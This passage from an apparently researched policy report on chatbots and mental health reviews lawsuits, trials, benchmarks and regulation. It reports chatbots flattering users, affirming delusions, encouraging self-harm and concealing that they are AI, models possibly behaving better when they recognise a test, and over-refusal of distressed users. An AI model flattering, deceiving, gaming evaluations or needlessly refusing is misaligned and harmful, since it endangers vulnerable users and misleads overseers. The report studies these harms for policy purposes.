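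The lawsuits probably deserve much of the credit, but not all. Senators began examining companion apps in April 2025, and the press covered the deaths widely. OpenAI's work on sycophancy followed complaints about the April update, before the Raines sued. The dates also don't show that the safeguards work, since teenagers can lie about their age and software can misjudge it. Some adults resented the changes at Character.AI, and one told 404 Media that a new model there felt "lobotomized."

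### A defendant without enough money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In a court filing that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes, it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." The costs alone may have been enough to bankrupt it. Computing cost $56.1 million from January through August, and the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to 404 Media figures that Bot Mutiny cites. It owed more than $50 million, Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports.

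The company held an auction at the start of December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app with a bid of over $32 million, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for other assets, including a license to some of the company's intellectual property. The court still has to approve both deals, at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

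In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. People injured before the sale generally could not then sue the new owner, even though the app would keep running. They would have to claim against the bankrupt company and would usually share what is left after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. The two bids total about $52 million, which would not cover nine awards the size of Kaley's $6 million even if no other creditor were paid.

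The sale also affects evidence. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale over the privacy of the chat logs, and that they count 2.1 million minors among more than 21 million American accounts. The company says it will not transfer minors' accounts or data to the buyer. That protects the minors' privacy, but a family that sues later may need those logs, so somebody would have to preserve them.

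Shavell's point about firms that cannot pay closely fits Character Technologies, which could collect subscriptions from millions of people while the possible cost of injuring them exceeded anything it would ever own. One way around this is to sue a richer partner, which is why Conway's decision to keep Google in the Garcia case mattered so much.

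## What studies show about chatbots and mental health

Published studies don't establish whether severe psychological harm from chatbots is rare or common. If a court or regulator had to rely on them alone, the developer or its accusers would probably lose, whichever carried the burden of persuasion. Researchers have run several large randomized trials since 2025, but these mostly measure loneliness, mood and attachment over a few weeks, rather than severe harms such as psychosis or disabling dependence.

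### Trials of everyday use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. After adjustment for time spent chatting, the voice groups ended slightly less lonely than the text group and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose freely, but less dependent.

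Fang and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. Heavier use may have caused this, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so people who were getting lonelier for other reasons may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome, though they published the unflattering result about heavy use. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT.

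In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 to make it either warm and eager for a relationship or cold and formal. Llama 3.1 is freely available and much smaller than the leading models. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People with the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and became more interested in having an AI companion. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers treat this pattern as a possible early sign of dependence, which is not a diagnosis.

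The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. But they did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the political conversations may have helped people rather than the emotional ones hurting them. The researchers did not assign people to those two groups at random, so this explanation is tentative.

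Kirk and colleagues also found that people rated the warm versions as more engaging, but their lead shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. A company that tests a new version on users for a few days could easily overestimate how much they will like it a month later.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters with one that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those who used the sycophantic version became less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one, although they spent just as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking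 to the sycophantic one. Similarly, in April 2025, users in a small OpenAI trial seemed to like a sycophantic update that the company soon had to withdraw.

In the most recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely and saw more people in person, perhaps because they asked friends and colleagues for help instead. Their mood and general well-being did not change detectably. As in the social media experiments, participants knew they had quit and may have expected to become more sociable. People unwilling to give up chatbots for two weeks at $40 a week were ineligible,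 which probably excluded the most dependent users.

| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Personal topics and free choice | Loneliness 0.03 higher with personal topics, on a scale from 1 to 4 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Warm and cold versions | No detectable difference in emotional health |
| Kirk and colleagues | Same trial | Emotional and political topics | Emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse with emotional topics |
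| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Sycophantic and neutral versions | Social satisfaction 0.20 standard deviations lower with sycophancy |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | Two weeks and one day without AI | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower after two weeks without AI |

None of these trials could have detected a rare, severe harm. The earlier example assumed 500 extra severe crises a year per million users, on top of the usual 5,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, a trial would need to follow about 330,000 people in each group for a year. The 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial would together have had less than one such crisis, on average, in four weeks. A chatbot trial as large as EAGLES would be a big improvement but still far too small to detect that increase.

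### Trials of chatbots as treatment

The evidence of benefit comes mostly from chatbots built for mental health. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes the Therabot trial that the FDA's advisers heard about in 2025. The trial included 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got the chatbot for four weeks, while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) says that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with the condition. That figure compares the same people before and after, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. Staff supervision may also have contributed to the improvement.

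In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) asked 147 adults to use a therapy app called ChatMind, talk to ChatGPT about their problems, or do neither for three weeks. On one depression questionnaire, the ChatGPT group improved by 0.44 standard deviations more than the group with no chatbot. The therapy app did about as well. But neither chatbot produced a significant improvement on a second depression questionnaire or in anxiety or well-being. The comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot was exploratory, and the two groups had only 103 people in total. The researchers excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment and recruited partly through another app from ChatMind's parent company.

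*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarizes a pooled analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 people. Chatbots reduced depression symptoms by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. The effect on depression would move someone in the middle of the range past about 10% of other people, a worthwhile benefit from a cheap app. Most of the trials lasted eight weeks or less, and the earliest date from 2016, so some of the chatbots were much simpler than current ones. The benefit may also fade. *AI Chatbots* (2026), an assessment by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), mentions one study in which symptoms had improved after two months but the benefit was negligible after three.

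Evidence on well-being and loneliness is mixed. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students with access to the wellness app Flourish had more positive emotions and a greater sense of belonging than students without it. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger did. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person helped more than texting with a chatbot, though the two people had met briefly beforehand. For someone with nobody to text, it may matter more how a chatbot compares with no company at all.

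### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, note that this comes to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people out of 800 million, and that nobody outside the company has validated the figures.

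These figures count people who seemed to be in trouble while using ChatGPT, many of whom would have been in trouble anyway, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT causes harm. A much higher percentage of callers to a suicide hotline would be suicidal, but that wouldn't mean the hotline makes people suicidal. The figures could also count a user whom ChatGPT talked out of suicide in the same way as one whom it encouraged.

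The estimates also depend on what people write, so they miss anyone who hides their symptoms and may include people who are joking or writing fiction. When conditions are this rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false cases. If it wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, it would produce about 400,000 false cases of psychosis or mania a week, most of the 560,000. Adding up the weekly figures would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

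Even an effect on a small percentage of users could involve many people. If ChatGPT made matters worse for 1% of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people in a week.

### Surveys, chat logs and health records

Surveys can reach people whom trials exclude. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Most were already getting professional care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. Users with many different conditions reported benefits. But those who had been suicidal in the past year reported relying on AI more, and receiving more replies that could facilitate harm, than the others did. They may have received more of these replies because they raised more dangerous subjects, and the survey cannot establish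 whether the replies worsened their mental health.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being, through less contact with people, but lower well-being could also lead people to use companions more. Van Swearingen (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, tracked users of the mental health app Ash over their first four weeks. Self-selection can make such an app look more helpful than it is, because people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve on their own, and those whom the app upsets may stop using it before the study ends.

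JCOTS describes a 2026 analysis of more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had severely harmed them. After one of them mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm just 56.4% of the time, and in almost 10% of cases it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The researchers chose these people because they had reported severe harm, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary users.

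Psychiatric records, by contrast, contain little about what the chatbot wrote. Au Yeung and colleagues cite early data from a large psychiatric service suggesting that chatbots may have worsened eating disorders and other existing conditions. Doctors are likely to record chatbot use only if somebody mentions it, and probably do so more often when it seems to have caused a problem. Such records can identify cases worth investigating, but they cannot show how many patients used a chatbot without trouble or with some benefit.

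### Case reports and "AI psychosis"

Psychiatrists and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. The person typically starts with everyday questions and drifts toward unusual beliefs, which the chatbot affirms. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, the most common themes are a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance that the user believes is mutual. Allan Brooks's belief that he had made a mathematical discovery, which led him to sue OpenAI, fits the broader pattern of grandiosity.

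Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose an explanation. Suppose a user suspects that colleagues are plotting against him:

1. He tells the chatbot, which sycophantically validates the suspicion.
2. He takes the validation as independent support and becomes more certain.
3. His next messages express more certainty. The chatbot bases its replies on the whole conversation, so it is now more likely to treat the plot as real.
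4. He confides less in people who might have disagreed with him, and the cycle continues.

Two of the authors say they have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British clinics. The experiments used only simulated users, so they do not show that this happens in people, though each step is plausible.

Doctors disagree about whether "AI psychosis" should be a distinct condition. Au Yeung and colleagues explain that a formal category could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, give researchers a common definition and help regulators count cases. Some cases also look unusual. People have long had delusions about technology, but a chatbot, unlike a radio, can answer questions and help develop the delusion. Most reported patients have delusions without the hallucinations or disordered speech that often accompany psychosis.

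However, a new diagnosis may be unnecessary, because existing ones may already cover these patients, with chatbot use recorded as a contributing factor. The name "AI psychosis" also implies a cause that nobody has established. Someone on the verge of psychosis might have become delusional anyway, just about something else. Dramatic cases are more likely to reach journalists, and the label could distract from other problems, such as mania and dependence. Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis," which seems sensible, since doctors can count cases without deciding what caused them. A plaintiff does not need a new diagnosis either, because a court can award damages for an ordinary psychotic episode if the chatbot caused it.

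### Would liability make chatbots less helpful?

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, the legal scholar Jess Miers and law student Ray Yeh argue that holding companies liable for users' suicides could do more harm than good. They argue that a company cannot reliably tell which conversations will precede a suicide. If it may have to pay for any of them, its safest policy is to answer every sign of distress with a hotline number or end the conversation. Many users turned to a chatbot because they found hotlines too intense or feared that someone would call the police, so they might then confide in nobody. Companies would also invest less in helping suicidal users. Miers and Yeh suggest considering a liability shield like the one Section 230 gives social media platforms.

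The evidence that chatbots benefit mental health is mostly self-reported. In a survey of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another survey, 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and over 92% of those users found it helpful. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues against more liability but concedes that the Replika data are a few years old and self-reported. The Replika survey also could not include users who had died. These limits don't justify dismissing the 30 users' answers, but they do mean the survey can't show how many lives Replika saved.

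Some independent work supports the worry about refusals. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people with more severe conditions were less keen for a chatbot to escalate in a crisis. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a sudden cutoff can feel like abandonment, especially after someone has confided in a chatbot. They offer a user's account of this but no data on how often it happens or what follows. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors after families sued, roughly as Miers and Yeh would predict.

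However, Miers and Yeh overstate how easily a company becomes liable, since a suicide after a conversation is not enough to win a case. After the lawsuits, OpenAI added parental controls and moved some sensitive chats to other models, so a company under legal pressure does not have to refuse these conversations. The comparison with Section 230 is also weak. Techdirt points out that before that law, a platform that tried to remove harmful posts could face more liability than one that did nothing, but users wrote those posts, and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. One reader commented on the article that a company unable to stop its chatbot from helping people kill themselves should have to "take their lumps." Broad protection from liability would also remove one reason for companies to study the harm.

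Miers and Yeh are still right that lawsuits are lopsided, because a family can sue over what a chatbot wrote but would have great difficulty suing over a helpful conversation that never took place. Liability therefore penalizes false approvals much more than false refusals. One correction, which the FDA's discussion paper suggests, is to count excessive caution as a failure in testing. Developers could also test whether blunt refusals do harm by randomly assigning users to receive either a hotline message alone or the same message followed by a continued, supportive conversation. The test would need human backup for anyone in immediate danger.

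### What each side could prove

JCOTS concluded in August 2026 that there was little evidence of "generalizable, population-level, causal connections" between chatbots' design features and emotional harm. It recommended legislation anyway, because some users had suffered extreme harm and companies had not shown enough commitment to confirming safety voluntarily. It also wanted companies to disclose more so that there would be better evidence.

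| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Warmer chatbots make users more attached | Established over four weeks, with one older model |
| Some mental health chatbots reduce depression symptoms | Established over weeks, though the size of the benefit is uncertain |
| Giving up AI makes regular users slightly less lonely | Plausible, from one trial whose participants knew they had quit |
| Chatbots trigger or worsen delusions in some vulnerable people | Plausible, from case reports and a credible mechanism |
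| Chatbots prevent some suicides | Plausible, from users' own accounts |
| Abrupt refusals harm some people in distress | Plausible, but nobody has measured how often |
| How many users suffer lasting psychological harm | Unknown |
| Whether chatbots prevent more severe crises than they cause | Unknown |
| Whether years of use are safe for teenagers or people prone to psychosis | Unknown |

Narrower claims would be easier to prove. A family with detailed chat logs might persuade a jury that a chatbot contributed to one person's death, even though nobody knows how common such deaths are. A developer might persuade the FDA that a supervised therapy chatbot helps adults with mild depression for a couple of months. Neither result would show whether a general-purpose chatbot is safe for a teenager who confides in it every night.

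## What can be shown before release when models change often

Suppose a developer tests a new version of its chatbot on 3,000 people, and none of them has a serious psychiatric event. As with drug trials of this size, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 700,000 of 700 million users. That limit assumes that the participants resemble the users, but volunteers for a company's trial probably include few people on the verge of psychosis.

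### How many people a trial needs

Some of those 700,000 would have become ill without the chatbot, so the developer needs a comparison. It can randomly give some testers the new version and others the old one. If *p*₁ is the share of people who have an event with the old version and *p*₂ the share with the new one, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

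With 7.84 in the formula, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its "power") and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes a trial roughly four times as big.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. This rate is a convenient baseline because a developer could compare how often such signs appear with each version.

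| Increase over 0.15% a week | People needed in each group | Extra people a week among 700 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (a doubling) | 15,600 | 1,050,000 |
| 50% | 52,000 | 525,000 |
| 10% | 1.1 million | 105,000 |
| 1% | 105 million | 10,500 |

A large developer could afford a trial big enough to detect a doubling, which would be about four times the size of EAGLES, the varenicline trial. A 10% increase would affect 105,000 people a week, but no plausible trial before release would detect it. It could be detected only after release, when only the developer could randomly assign users to versions and see their conversations. A small company might never detect it, because an app with 50,000 users could not reliably detect an increase of less than about 75% even if every user took part.

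The developer can run a smaller trial by recruiting people at high risk. If 5% of them would have a serious event during the trial even without the chatbot, about 430 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But it is hard to justify giving vulnerable people a chatbot that may harm them unless clinicians monitor them, and clinicians who step in may prevent the harm the trial is meant to measure.

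Recruiting more people does not make slow harms appear sooner. If the developer changed the model every four weeks, a participant in a six-month trial would use six or seven versions. Trials before release can therefore find little except large effects that appear quickly.

### Tests with simulated users

A developer can test a new version much faster by having another AI model play the user. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, based such a test on real cases:

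1. They collected 18 reported cases of severe harm, three each involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5 turned the cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes.
3. GPT-5 also wrote each user's messages in advance, with symptoms that worsened in stages.
4. Four models replied to the messages, producing 157,054 exchanges.
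5. A smaller OpenAI model judged whether each reply, apart from those to the opening messages, made further harm more likely, less likely or neither.

About 37% of the rated replies made harm more likely. GPT-5 gave helpful replies 87% of the time on average, while Euryale, a model popular for companionship and role-play, did so 26% of the time. More than half of the harmful replies came in the early stages, when the signs of trouble were indirect. In one suicide scenario, the user mentioned setting bills to autopay and writing down passwords for a relative, and Google's Gemma praised this as practical.

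These results are useful for finding weaknesses, but they cannot show how the chatbots would affect people. The simulated user's messages were fixed in advance, so the user got worse however good the replies were. The researchers also had not checked the AI judge against clinicians, and the judge came from the same company as the best-scoring model.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems. Its simulated user responded to what the chatbot wrote and tried to draw out unsafe replies. The researchers combined five conditions, such as mania and depression, with six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan, and ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots' behavior grew more concerning as conversations went on, which a test with single questions would miss. When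 the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's next five replies were also safer on average.

Twenty-seven clinicians also rated some of the exchanges. The AI judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.49, while the clinicians' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.41. The AI judge was therefore about as good as another clinician, but a pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary if experts disagree this much.

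Clinicians agree more when they have detailed instructions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) gave six clinicians a scoring guide for 90 simulated conversations. The clinicians' agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI judges using the same guide did about as well overall, but missed 15% to 23% of the instances that most clinicians rated as potentially very harmful. The simulated users also tended to repeat themselves, and they often revealed more or less about their suicidal thoughts than the researchers had intended, which matters because people who only hint at suicide are the hardest to recognize. Bentley and colleagues warn against treating their test as a comprehensive certification.

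Both tests used fairly short conversations, with at most 10 exchanges in Weilnhammer's. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe* (2026), the psychiatrist Allen Frances describes a proposal by two developers in Stockholm to use scripts based on real clinical presentations and see how a chatbot changes over 20, 50 or 100 exchanges. Frances calls it the most promising approach he has seen, but in February 2026 the developers had no results and were still looking for a clinical partner.

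### EUDAIMONIA and real messages

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on messages people sent to ChatGPT. A third of its 969 opening messages are real, and the rest are AI rewrites of real ones. Its 3,147 checks cover nine kinds of behavior, including flattery, tricks to prolong the conversation and offering the chatbot as a substitute for human company.

Of the 26 models, xAI's Grok 4.7 did best, failing 13.8% of the checks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. Grok 3 did worst, failing 67.3%, so xAI went from last place to first in 19 months. These percentages do not show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers chose checks that at least one of three older models had failed.

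Developers could have trained their models on the opening messages, which became public in May 2026. The researchers therefore kept 229 longer conversations secret. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September, also did best on those, so their progress does not seem to come from memorizing the test.

### From risky replies to harmed users

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed check in EUDAIMONIA marks behavior that earlier research links to risk but does not show that anyone came to harm. *TherapyProbe* (2026), which also used simulated users, recommends human studies before anyone makes clinical decisions based on its findings. Scholars writing to the FDA through Stanford HAI (2025), a university AI institute, take a stricter position, saying that benchmarks measure only what a model does and cannot support claims about patients' health.

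Trials with people can supply part of the evidence that benchmarks alone lack about how a chatbot's behavior affects users. Given Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of sycophantic chatbots, a lower flattery score seems likely to mean some benefit to users. It is less clear what a lower warmth score means, because Kirk and colleagues found more attachment but no detectable effect on emotional health. EUDAIMONIA also penalizes a chatbot for using "we" as if it were human, though there is little evidence that this harms anyone. A regulator that set a pass mark for the total score would treat all these behaviors as if their effects were known. Drug regulators take a similar risk when they rely on early indicators of benefit, and drugs approved that way had more safety problems later.

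Outside researchers often test a different version of a model from the one the public uses. They usually reach it through the programming interface meant for software developers, while the public version may have memory, a choice of personalities and different standing instructions. Scholars at Stanford HAI want companies to open the public versions to outside testing. They also want an independent evaluator, similar to the US standards agency that tests face recognition software. This would cost companies little compared with a clinical trial and would make other tests more informative.

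Some models can also recognize a test and behave better during it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that training may encourage this. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no sign of it in their conversations, but a model could notice a test without writing that it had. Developers can reduce the problem by replaying real conversations, with users' consent, and checking how the new version would have replied.

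### Releasing in stages

Staged release lets a developer collect evidence while few people are at risk. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes how one company released an AI coach for people to use between therapy sessions. Licensed therapists tested it first and suggested changes. Some therapy clients then tried it in a pilot before the company released it more widely.

A general-purpose chatbot could go through similar stages, ending with a release to 1% of users. With 700 million users, that would be 7 million people. If the developer spent a week comparing them with 7 million people still using the old version, it could probably detect a 4% increase in signs of suicidal planning.

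The developer should decide in advance what findings would make it stop a release. Otherwise people who want to launch can overrule a bad sign, as OpenAI did with its testers' unease before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The rule should also name only a few important measures, because a company that checks ten independent ones, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

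The stopping rule also determines who bears the burden of persuasion. Suppose 10,000 people use each version for a week, and 0.15% of each group show signs of suicidal planning. The data would still be consistent with the new version raising that rate by about 70%. A rule that stops a release only when the data show harm would let this one go ahead, while a rule that requires the data to exclude an increase of more than 10% would block it. Excluding an increase that small would take at least half a million people in each group.

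No small company could meet the stricter rule, but a small company puts fewer people at risk. A 70% increase at an app with 50,000 users would affect about 50 more people a week, far fewer than a 10% increase at a chatbot with 700 million. Regulators could therefore require more precise evidence as the audience grows, as REACH requires more data about chemicals sold in larger volumes. An app for lonely teenagers might still deserve stricter treatment than other apps of its size.

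A week-long comparison misses harms that develop slowly, whatever the rule. To look for them, a developer could keep a random group of users on the old version for several months after everyone else has switched, then survey both groups. Keeping people on the old version would be hard to defend if the new one fixed a known danger, but it seems reasonable for an update that mainly makes the chatbot more likable.

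### When old evidence supports a new version

Carpenter and Ezell point out that developers and their customers can modify an AI model in many ways, which makes it harder than with a drug to decide what counts as a new product and which versions' data can be pooled. A new filter for dangerous content may leave most conversations unchanged, while retraining can change all of them.

A newer version is not necessarily safer. In Weilnhammer's tests, newer chatbots generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, but Grok 4 did worse than Grok 3 and had the worst score of the nine. Grok 4.7 then came first in EUDAIMONIA. The two tests measure different things, but Grok 4's record would have been a poor guide to Grok 4.7. A model can also improve overall while getting worse in one area. Claude Opus 5.5 failed slightly fewer checks than Opus 4.7, but its rate of failing to disclose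 that it was an AI, when users seemed to take it for a person, rose by 16 percentage points.

Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each increased a risk by 3%, the total increase would be 34%. A developer that compared each version only with the previous one might not detect any of these increases. The developer should also compare new versions with a fixed older one, which it would have to keep running.

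Evidence about a trait, such as sycophancy, is likely to stay useful longer than evidence about one version of a model. A trial can measure how sycophancy affects people, and a quick test can then measure how sycophantic each update is. If an update is no more sycophantic than the version in the trial and differs little in other ways, it seems reasonable to rely on the old result. The FDA's predetermined change control plans could set limits on how much an update can differ. The developer would need a new trial after a larger change, such as a new underlying model or a memory of past conversations, because it might cause harms the old trial didn't test for.

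### Should AI need approval before release?

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, argues for FDA-style oversight of foundation models, the large models on which companies build many products. Carpenter and Ezell explain that such oversight can be powerful because a regulator that can refuse a product can make the company test it more than it otherwise would, and a company that expects to need more approvals has a reason to cooperate.

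This argument also works for psychological harm. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy. A regulator with a veto could have demanded such a test, though it might not have thought to. But a regulator could not reasonably demand proof that a new chatbot causes no small increase in suicidality, because no trial before release could provide that proof. The regulator could instead ask for results from quick tests, a trial that would reveal large effects, and a plan for staged release.

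Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's system would transfer easily to the most advanced AI models, though they do not call it impossible. They argue that approval works for medicines because regulators can identify the product and its maker, know most of the things that could go wrong, and can see that the tests took place. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, similarly thinks approval suits finished applications better than foundation models, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a foundation model might do.

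Unknown harms are a less serious problem here than for AI risks in general, because psychiatrists already know how to diagnose depression, psychosis and suicidality, even if they cannot predict every way a chatbot might contribute to them. A more serious problem is that developers retune chatbots so often that the product is hard to define. A regulator could approve a developer's testing process and inspect it continuously, more like a bank examiner than a drug reviewer, but it would need enough staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and that five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do further studies.

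Approval can also drive out careful companies. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes Woebot, an early therapy chatbot used in more than 120 countries. It shut down while seeking FDA approval, partly because the agency had not worked out how to regulate it and partly because of competition from chatbots that did not seek approval. Woebot's users may have lost something valuable, so this looks like a false refusal. But requiring its competitors to seek approval too would have removed the second cause.

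In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments should impose some kinds of rules without waiting for strong evidence. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as duties to assess risks, monitor products and report incidents. They argue that thin evidence can justify delaying the first kind but is a reason to adopt the second, because those rules produce evidence. They also cite legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. Without a duty to keep records, a company that documents dangers may therefore be worse off than one that does not.

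This argument is the strongest of them when applied to psychological harm, because developers hold most of the data and can run the most informative experiments. It amounts to giving developers the burden of production now and deciding later who should carry the burden of persuasion. Dohnány and colleagues similarly want developers to assess mental health risks and monitor them after release, whether or not a model is meant for clinical use. But Casper and colleagues are too optimistic when they call the downside of a duty such as registering a model practically negligible. Registration under REACH produced many incomplete files, and incident reports would not show how often chatbots cause harm, just as they did not for varenicline. The duties would have to specify useful comparisons, such as the rate of suicidal messages with the old and new versions of a model.

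Others want evidence of harm before governments impose major restrictions. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants to keep the existing rules until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. They also quote California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. Both statements were about AI in general, and the vetoed bill concerned catastrophes rather than users' mental health.

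Casado is right to ask about marginal risk. A person who confides in a chatbot might otherwise have talked to a friend, scrolled through social media or told nobody, and the chatbot's effect depends on which of these it replaces. But outsiders cannot measure marginal risk well without the developer's help, and Sachs's point about incentives applies to a developer that wins when evidence is lacking. The case for waiting for evidence is much stronger when it applies only to bans and similar restrictions. In an article that Casper and colleagues criticize, 17 researchers take roughly this position. They want strong evidence before "highly committal policy" but also call for monitoring and incident reports.

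## California and New York laws on chatbots for minors

In about a year, California's lawmakers passed three bills on children's use of companion chatbots, and each placed the burden of proof differently. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, signed SB 243 the same month, and signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. New York banned particular chatbot features in October 2026. Roughly half of teenagers say they use companion chatbots, and 11% say they do so daily, according to figures in *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

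| Law | What a company must do | If the evidence on harm is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 (vetoed) | Keep a chatbot from children unless it is "not foreseeably capable" of listed behaviors | Children probably do not get the chatbot |
| SB 243 | Make disclosures and have a plan for suicidal users | Sale continues |
| SB 1119 | Assess and reduce risks to children before release, and keep records | Sale continues once the company has done the assessment |
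| New York's S9051-B | Remove twelve kinds of features for minors | The features stay banned |

### The bill Newsom vetoed

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of behaviors such as encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, or engaging in sexually explicit interactions (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025). This default was close to requiring proof of safety before sale, although the bill did not create an approval process. In a lawsuit, the state would ordinarily have had to prove a violation. But courts often make a defendant prove that it qualifies for an exception to a ban, so a company might have had to show that its chatbot was safe enough.

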